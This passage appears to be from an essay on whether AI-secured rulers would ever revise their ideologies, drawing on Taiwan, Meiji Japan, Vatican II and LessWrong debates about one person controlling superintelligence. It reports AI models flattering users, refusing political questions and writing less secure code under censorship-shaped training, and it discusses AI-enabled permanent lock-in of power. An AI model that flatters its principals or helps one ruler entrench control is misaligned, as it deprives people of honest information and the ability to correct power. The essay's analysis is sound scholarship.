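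For ordinary people the evidence is mixed. The political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could watch West German television were, if anything, more satisfied with their government, perhaps because the programs made their evenings more enjoyable. Egorov and Sonin's survey describes an experiment in which Chen and Yang gave people in China access to the uncensored internet. Those who took in the new information changed their beliefs and plans, but few looked for it on their own.

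A regime can cut itself off from the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did. Caplan thinks this works for a few generations at most, because a closed country stops learning and eventually becomes too weak to defend itself. A single world government would not have this problem. Its officials would have no better society to compare theirs with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A world of a few equally totalitarian states would be nearly as stable, unless one of them broke up and part of it became free.

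Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. These numbers are guesses, as he more or less admits, but they show how much he thinks the risk depends on whether a regime has neighbours. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subdue the rest. Caplan doubted that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. Forethought's essay on lock-in accepts his point about comparison and adds that the world is more interconnected than ever, so past disunity is weak evidence about the future.

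### Measuring a country without letting it speak

AI could give rulers much of the information they now have to get from free people. Satellite images and software can estimate a harvest without relying on the official whose promotion depends on it, and anyone using them would reject a report of 450 tonnes of rice per hectare. A language model can also read and summarise millions of complaints for a ministry, which no staff of human censors could do.

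AI might remove one of the better reasons dictators have had for allowing some press freedom. Egorov and Sonin divide a ruler's sources into public media and secret services, and each has a drawback. Citizens can read the same free newspapers as the ruler, and secret policemen expect a share of power. In earlier work with Sergei Guriev, they found that dictatorships with more oil had less media freedom. An oil-rich ruler can manage without knowing what his bureaucrats are doing, while a poorer one needs journalists to find out. If AI could monitor the bureaucrats instead, the poorer ruler could also close the newspapers.

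An AI adviser would also change the calculation in the model of the disloyal minister. The opposition can't promise a program a house or a career, so *R* might be close to zero, and the ruler could have an adviser that was both competent and loyal. But he would then have to worry that whoever built it had given it other loyalties.

Opinion is harder to measure than crops because people who know that a machine reads their messages will start to write with it in mind. Preference falsification would then spread from public meetings to private conversation. A system might still detect signs that people can't easily control, such as what they buy or whom they avoid, but a ruler would have no sample of honest opinions to check its guesses against. The earlier example of ten people also shows that he would need to know more than their opinions.

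Surveillance can deprive a government of information by deterring protests that would signal that something is wrong. In 2023 the economist Martin Beraja and his colleagues reported that local authorities in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The technology, which predates today's language models, can identify protesters but not their grievances.

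Newer systems can also process what people say. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts used to work on code for a tool that would scan social media for calls to protest about human rights in China. The tool's promoters said its reports went to the Chinese authorities. A government could learn from such reports what its critics want, but the tool appears to have been meant to warn of demonstrations.

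### Software that tells rulers what they want to hear

Nero's judges flattered him because they were afraid. Language models have flattered users for a different reason. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers train models on those ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users.

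Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford measured the habit later that year. They gave eleven leading models descriptions of things that users had done. The models endorsed the users' behaviour about 50 per cent more often than people did, including in cases that involved deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering model came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

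The participants in Cheng's experiments were discussing quarrels with friends and partners, so the results may not apply to reports of famine. A government could also train a model to be blunt. But someone has to decide that the blunt model is better, and in a dictatorship that person is the ruler or an official who is afraid of him. Mao's officials sent him harvest figures that he wanted to hear, and the users in Cheng's experiments likewise preferred answers that agreed with them.

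Censorship creates a different kind of error. In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused to answer about 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 per cent. A ruler could keep an uncensored model for himself, but his officials would probably use the censored one. Any model trained mainly on text written under censorship will also have few honest complaints in its training data.

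The damage may also spread to work that has nothing to do with politics. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 model to write computer code and found serious security flaws in 19 per cent of the results. When it told the model the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thinks this may be an unintended effect of training the model to follow the party line, though it could not establish the cause. The results point to a possible risk of censorship, but they come from one model released in January 2025 and are weak evidence about the latest systems.

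### A failing policy or a wrong standard?

A ruler who avoids all these traps and has a system that reports exactly what is happening in his country would quickly find out when a policy was failing by his own standard. Mao wanted more grain, and he would have learned from accurate figures that he was getting less. But Franco could not have learned from any figure that his ban on political parties was unjust, and even a perfect count of illegal meetings would only have led him to conclude that the police needed to work harder.

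Caplan similarly argues that Soviet and Chinese rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and loosened when conditions were much better. In his view, the regimes could have continued these policies, but new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for them. So a ruler can know how many people a policy is killing without seeing the deaths as a reason to stop.

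Many ideologies include predictions, so the distinction is less sharp than it sounds. Soviet leaders had promised to overtake the West in living standards, so well-stocked Western supermarkets were evidence against them by a test they had chosen. Accurate information is much more dangerous to such an ideology than to one that promises salvation after death or demands obedience to a bloodline. Rulers can also protect an ideology by dropping the prediction, as China's leaders did when they put off communism for a century.

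The four historical revisions depended on different kinds of learning.

| Revision | What the people in charge came to believe | Could better measurement have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| China after Mao | Communes and central planning were keeping the country poor and weak | Yes, for the most part |
| Meiji Japan | Japan could not expel the foreigners, and needed their methods to stay independent | Yes |
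| Second Vatican Council | Governments should not coerce people in religion, even on behalf of the truth | No |
| Spain after Franco | Most colleagues would accept a democratic reform | Yes, but not whether democracy was right |

Japan is the simplest case. Its new rulers wanted national strength before and after the change, and naval guns showed them accurately how much they had. China's economic reforms were mostly similar, since Deng judged markets by whether they made a socialist state richer. The party's verdict on the Cultural Revolution drew on a little more than such measurements, because many of the officials who reached it had been victims and knew from experience what the campaign had done to people. That knowledge is harder to put in a report than military strength or wealth.

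The bishops in Rome changed the standard by which they judged the old teaching. It had not failed by its own standard, since Spanish governments had been fairly successful at keeping Protestants from worshipping in public. Some bishops had practical worries about looking hypocritical, but the declaration rests on an argument about human dignity, and it owes much to Murray, whose superiors had once suppressed his views. An AI system could make such arguments too, but whether a ruler would hear them depends on what he had trained it to say.

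Most members of the Cortes seem to have learned something else, if Sánchez-Cuenca is right that they mainly watched one another. Suárez's bill influenced them much as one extra critic influences others in Kuran's theory. The Catholic reformers also learned that they had a majority only when the bishops voted in November 1962.

A regime with good AI might have found out about both groups first. Caplan argued in 2008 that better surveillance would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, because the real threat comes from secret sceptics inside the party, whom cameras can't identify. He thought brain scans might one day identify them. A system that reads every official's drafts and messages might identify some of them without brain scans. If the Curia had had such a system in 1962, it could have learned that most bishops would reject its draft on revelation, and it could have postponed the vote.

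## Would a ruler who feared nothing still revise?

Fear has pushed rulers both towards revision and away from it. The threat of Western warships convinced Japan's new leaders that they had to learn from foreigners, while fear of absorption by South Korea has kept North Korea's officials from reforming. A ruler whose soldiers were loyal machines might escape both pressures, which would give him less need to change his ideology but also make changing it less risky.

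### The case for secure power

Seth Herd (2026) takes the optimistic view in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He imagines one person with no rivals controlling an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He thinks power has seemed to corrupt people because they had to compete for it and could never be sure of keeping it. A king who lost his throne might also lose his life and his family. Herd expects that if that danger went away, most rulers would become less defensive and, over decades or centuries, better people.

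Generosity would also become cheap. Russian nobles kept their serfs in bondage partly because freeing them would have impoverished the nobles, but a ruler whose machines produced everything could make his subjects rich just by asking. (Herd says he learned about serfdom entirely by asking AI models.)

Such a ruler could also get honest advice. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter its owner only if he told it to, and that he would remember giving the order, whereas people usually don't notice when they deceive themselves. Critics would still call the ruler a tyrant, and he would probably ask the system whether they had a point. Herd also thinks someone with secure power would be unlikely to bind himself permanently to one set of values, because he would be giving up his own freedom. The long-run future would then depend more on what the ruler came to believe later than on what he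 believed when he took power.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance that the person in control would be cruel enough to make the future horrible at 1 to 10 per cent. He stresses how uncertain these personal estimates are. He would prefer that nobody build such a system until people understand it better. He defends a single ruler only as possibly the least bad option.

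Egorov and Sonin's model of dictators supports part of this argument. In the model, a ruler who has killed his rivals cannot risk losing power, so he picks loyal advisers over competent ones. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not have that reason to put loyalty first. But a gentler ruler may still keep his doctrine. Franco had eased repression by the late 1950s, yet he held to his principles until he died.

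### Leopold's two countries

Herd developed his essay during a month-long exchange with another LessWrong writer, cousin_it. In their published debate about the dangers of AI that answers to only a few people (cousin_it and Herd, 2026), cousin_it replies that subjects have usually fared worse when their rulers had more power over them. King Leopold II treated Belgians well as their constitutional monarch, while his agents brutalised the people of the Congo, which he ruled as his private property.

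Herd answers that Leopold wanted profits from rubber, which a ruler with unlimited wealth would not need. cousin_it's other example, the treatment of Native Americans by settlers who did not need their labour, has the same weakness because the settlers wanted land, so neither example separates power from greed. But Leopold did hand the Congo over to the Belgian state in 1908, after an international campaign against him that a ruler who depended on nobody could have ignored.

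cousin_it also doubts that a ruler would accept an honest adviser, citing the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. A ruler with a flattering system might gradually come to see other people as less important or less real. Herd concedes some of this in a footnote. He expects that leaders would attract flatterers, avoid people who raised painful questions and perhaps order their AI to be sycophantic, so their views might stay fixed for a while. He thinks that over centuries most would still change.

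A reader's comment on the debate exposes a gap in this argument from patience. Even if there is some chance every day that the ruler will begin to reflect seriously, he might first make a request that rules reflection out. Suppose that the yearly chance of the first event is *a* and the yearly chance of the second is *b*. If both chances are small and constant, the probability that reflection comes first is about

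*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If reflection and the request that prevents it are equally likely each year, reflection has a one-half chance of coming first, whether the yearly chance of each is 1 per cent or one in a million. Unlimited time makes it almost certain that one of the two will happen, but it does not favour reflection over the request. For reflection to come first nine times out of ten, it would have to be nine times as likely each year as the request.

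Herd's claim that people rarely bind themselves therefore matters a great deal, but it is open to doubt. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that future technology might let people edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could choose to be unshakeably certain of his faith, or to obey a teacher and never want to stop. Even a well-meaning ruler might think it reckless to leave his values open to change if a fascist movement could later replace them. MacAskill also expects that people who seize total power would be unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic, while Herd thinks the powerful are only modestly worse than average. Neither can measure a future ruler's character, but Herd's argument holds only if the ruler, however kind, keeps asking whether he is wrong.

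### Strong parties that gave way

No historical ruler has had the security Herd describes, but some strong ruling parties have held free elections when they could have resisted. Slater and Wong (2012), in *Conceding and Thriving*, offer an explanation. Soldiers who restore democracy must leave office, but a party can hold a free election and win it. They argue that a party is most likely to take this risk when three conditions hold:

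1. It is strong enough to expect victory.
2. It has received a clear warning that its power has begun to decline.
3. Its leader decides that reform is the best way to preserve what remains.

The warning might be a bad election result, an economic crisis, mass protest or pressure from a foreign patron. Slater and Wong call the period just after the peak of a party's power the "bittersweet spot". At the peak, the party has no reason to change, and if it waits too long, it will lose the election. In a later article, *The Strength to Concede* (2013), they describe the third condition as a search for a new way to justify the party's rule, which brings the theory close to ideological revision.

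Their 2022 book extends the theory to twelve Asian cases and adds that rulers must expect the country to stay stable after the change. Hanelt's review *From Development to Democracy* (2023) calls Taiwan by far the clearest example.

### Taiwan under Chiang Ching-kuo

The Kuomintang, or Nationalist Party, fled to Taiwan in 1949 after losing China's civil war to the Communists. It imposed martial law, banned new parties and claimed to be the government of all China. James Soong, a former aide to Chiang Ching-kuo, recalls in a memoir that retaking the mainland was a "sacred duty" (Soong (2022), *The Inside Story of Taiwan's Quiet Revolution*). The claim to govern all China also protected the party at home, because members of parliament elected on the mainland in the late 1940s kept their seats for decades on the grounds that nobody could hold new elections there.

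Chiang Ching-kuo, whose father had led the retreat, became premier in 1972 and president in 1978. By then Taiwan had lost its seat at the United Nations, and the United States was about to transfer recognition to Beijing. In 1977 rioters burned down a police station after allegations of ballot tampering. In 1984 gangsters murdered Henry Liu, a journalist in the United States who had written an unflattering biography of Chiang. According to Soong, investigators found that Taiwan's intelligence service had approved the killing. Chiang saw the danger to his party. "If we don't rejuvenate the KMT, people will give up on the party," he said, according to Taipei Times' *JAN. 8 to Jan. 14* (2018).

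In September 1986 dissidents founded the Democratic Progressive Party in defiance of martial law, and Chiang let it survive. On 7 October he told Katharine Graham, chairman of The Washington Post, that he would soon lift martial law, as Ma Ying-jeou, an official who had worked on the reforms, recounts in the Heritage Foundation's *Democracy in China, Part 2*. The new party won 21.6 per cent of the vote that December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Martial Law in Taiwan to End Tonight*. Martial law ended at midnight on 14 July 1987. Like Deng, Chiang opened one part of the doctrine to challenge but closed off another. The law that replaced martial law allowed new parties, but only if they opposed communism and supported the unification of Taiwan with China.

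Chiang died on 13 January 1988, and his vice-president, Lee Teng-hui, took over. In the elections of December 1989, the Kuomintang won 14 of 21 mayoral and county posts and 94 of 130 legislative seats. Soong, by then the party's secretary-general, describes this as an unprecedented defeat, although the party won 72 per cent of those seats. The members from the mainland left parliament at the end of 1991. The Kuomintang won 71 per cent of the vote for a new National Assembly that December, and 53 per cent in the legislative election a year later. Global Taiwan Institute's *The End of Martial Law* (2017) describes the contentious constitutional reform of 1992 that led to the first multi-party presidential election, which Lee won in March 1996 with 54 per cent. Soong broke with the party in 1999 to run for president as an independent, and split its vote in the election of March 2000. The Democratic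 Progressives won the presidency with 39 per cent, while the Kuomintang's candidate got 23 per cent.

The party had therefore kept the presidency for almost thirteen years after martial law ended. It had also quietly stopped preparing to retake the mainland, a change Soong dates to the years of Chiang's leadership.

Chiang's strength did help. Lee wrote that nobody else would have dared to end martial law, and that the old parliament would not have listened to Lee without Chiang's earlier decisions. This fits Herd's idea that a secure ruler can risk changes that a weaker one can't. But Chiang still needed American weapons and faced growing protests. At a Hoover Institution event, the sociologist Thomas Gold attributed the breakthrough of 1987 to both demands from below and Chiang's choice. Chiang was also old and ill. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reform in Taiwan*, published in December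 1986, reports that the reform was usually explained by his wish to leave a good legacy. A ruler who expected to live forever could keep postponing such reform.

### Where Slater and Wong's theory fails

Croissant's review *From Development to Democracy* (2023) points out that six of the twelve cases in Slater and Wong's book avoided democratisation, so strength alone isn't enough to make a regime democratise. Croissant also asks how anyone could know that Singapore's ruling party lacked confidence in the country's stability. If the only evidence is that the party did not reform, the theory can explain any outcome.

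In 2012 Slater and Wong thought Singapore's ruling party was in an ideal position to concede democracy, because it had just suffered a mild setback at the polls. It did not, and in May 2025 its share of the vote rose from 61 to 66 per cent. Malaysia's ruling party responded to a warning in 1998 with repression. It stayed in power for another twenty years, then lost an election, and its former leader went to jail.

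Gammon (2023) argues in *Dictating democratisation* that it is also hard to tell whether the rulers of Taiwan and South Korea "jumped" or "were pushed", because they faced sustained protest and repression might have made the unrest worse. Rulers can also take back what they concede, as happened in Thailand and Myanmar. Myanmar's generals let an elected civilian party share power after 2015, then seized full control in 2021 after that party won a second landslide.

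Slater and Wong may overstate the part strength played, but their theory still weakens Herd's argument. A fully secure ruler would have ample confidence but would never receive a warning of trouble. Gammon describes China as already partly in this position, because the party represses dissent so well that it receives few reliable signs of trouble. The political scientist Michael Miller argues that democratisation is most likely when it would shift power only slightly, according to Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022). For someone with absolute power, sharing any real part of it would be a large shift.

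However, these theories are about rulers who submit to elections. A secure ruler could give up central planning or a state religion without giving up any power, as Deng did with planning. What happened in Asia suggests that a secure ruler would be unlikely to let anyone else overrule him, but it is much weaker evidence about whether he would change his own policies.

### How safe were the four reformers?

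The four main cases differ in how much danger the rulers faced. The order below, from most to least threatened, is a matter of judgement.

| Case | Pressure on the rulers | What they hoped to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Meiji Japan | High: foreign fleets and discontented samurai | National independence and their new hold on government |
| Spain after Franco | Fairly high: strikes and a divided regime | The monarchy, national unity and their careers |
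| China after Mao | Moderate: poverty and a discredited campaign, but no organised rival | Communist Party rule |
| Second Vatican Council | Low: no outside power could easily remove the bishops | The Church's authority to teach |

Japan's leaders, who faced the most danger, changed their methods but kept the goal of national strength. The bishops faced the least and changed their view of what governments ought to do. This lends Herd some support, since people under less threat may find it easier to reconsider their goals.

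But the bishops weren't free of pressure. Some lived under communist governments, and American Catholics had to answer the charge that they would abolish religious freedom if they could. The bishops also had to persuade one another, which a lone ruler wouldn't have to do. Paul VI reserved the decision on contraception for himself and kept the old teaching. None of the four cases directly tests what a fully secure ruler would do.

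### How ten safe years can become ten thousand

In MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", a ruler who is not yet fully secure needs only enough safety now to gain more later. He might spend his first ten years replacing unreliable officers with machines, and the next twenty getting so far ahead of other countries that none could threaten him. He need not start out planning to rule forever. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to bring new dangers as well, such as easily made biological weapons, and thinks surveillance introduced to prevent them could help keep a government in power.

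The table uses invented numbers to show the chance that a ruler is still in power. In the first column, he faces a 10 per cent risk of losing power each decade. In the second, he divides his reign into periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on, and faces a 10 per cent risk in each. In the third, the periods double in the same way, but the risk halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5.

| Years since taking power | Same risk every decade | Periods double, same risk in each | Periods double, risk halves each time |
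|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | 73% | 81% | 86% |
| 70 | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 150 | 21% | 66% | 82% |
| 310 | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| 10,230 | Practically 0% | 35% | 81% |

The ruler in the second column gains a great deal of time but will eventually fall. The ruler in the third column has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power, because his risks in successive decades, 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, never add up to more than 20 per cent. More than half of his total chance of falling comes in the first decade.

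The crucial assumption is that the ruler can keep halving the risk. No past ruler has managed this for long, because rivals also adapt and rulers grow old. AI could change both, but a ruler might still run out of ways to make himself safer.

The example also doesn't specify what he believes. A commenter on MacAskill (2025), *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, objects that the argument holds the ruler's motives constant. This is fair, since a man who has ruled for 150 years could have changed his mind many times. But he might have made himself safe by removing the officers, journalists and foreign rivals who could have given him a reason to change it. Each removal could then make revision less likely, even if he never decided to make his ideology permanent.

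### What would keep revision possible

In the invented example, limits on a ruler would do the most good in the first decade, while he could still lose. Time limits are the simplest kind. MacAskill proposes reversing the logic of escape velocity with short, renewable commitments. The country leading in AI might pause development for one month, then decide whether to pause for another. A worldwide convention might adopt a constitution that lasted only a year. If nobody acted, the arrangement would lapse, so its supporters would have to keep making the case for it.

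The same commenter points out that renewals for longer and longer periods could gradually become a lock-in. Keeping every term short would help, as would letting people the ruler did not appoint decide whether to renew. The ruler's authority over military AI systems could also expire, so that they would stop taking his orders unless an independent body renewed it. This would work only if he could not retrain the systems first.

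Several centres of power would give such a body some independence, but Herd and cousin_it disagree about how far to divide control of AI. Herd fears that if many people had systems capable of inventing weapons, the most vicious would strike first, and that preventing this would require surveillance of everyone. cousin_it replies that defences would also improve, so one person's AI could cure a virus that another's designed. A country could avoid part of this dispute by dividing control of a single system, so that major changes to it would need approval from legislators, judges and several officials. Herd himself thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person. The group would still need members who could say no without losing their places.

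Dissent needs protection for the same reason. Chiang paid close attention to a newspaper sympathetic to the opposition, and Soong would visit its editor to explain which of its proposals the government would adopt now, later or never. That channel existed because Chiang wanted it. A future ruler could close his critics' newspapers and tell his AI to stop disagreeing with him, unless others controlled those decisions. If a rule required any order to soften the AI's advice to be made public, other people would at least know about it.

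All these measures make a ruler less secure, so he is unlikely to accept them once he can refuse. They also risk bringing back the fear that Herd blames for much of the cruelty of past rulers. But a ruler who could still lose power has less to fear if he knows he will keep his life and freedom afterwards. When the Kuomintang lost the presidency in 2000, its leaders stayed free and could run again. The party won it back in 2008 under Ma Ying-jeou, who had helped Chiang plan the reforms.
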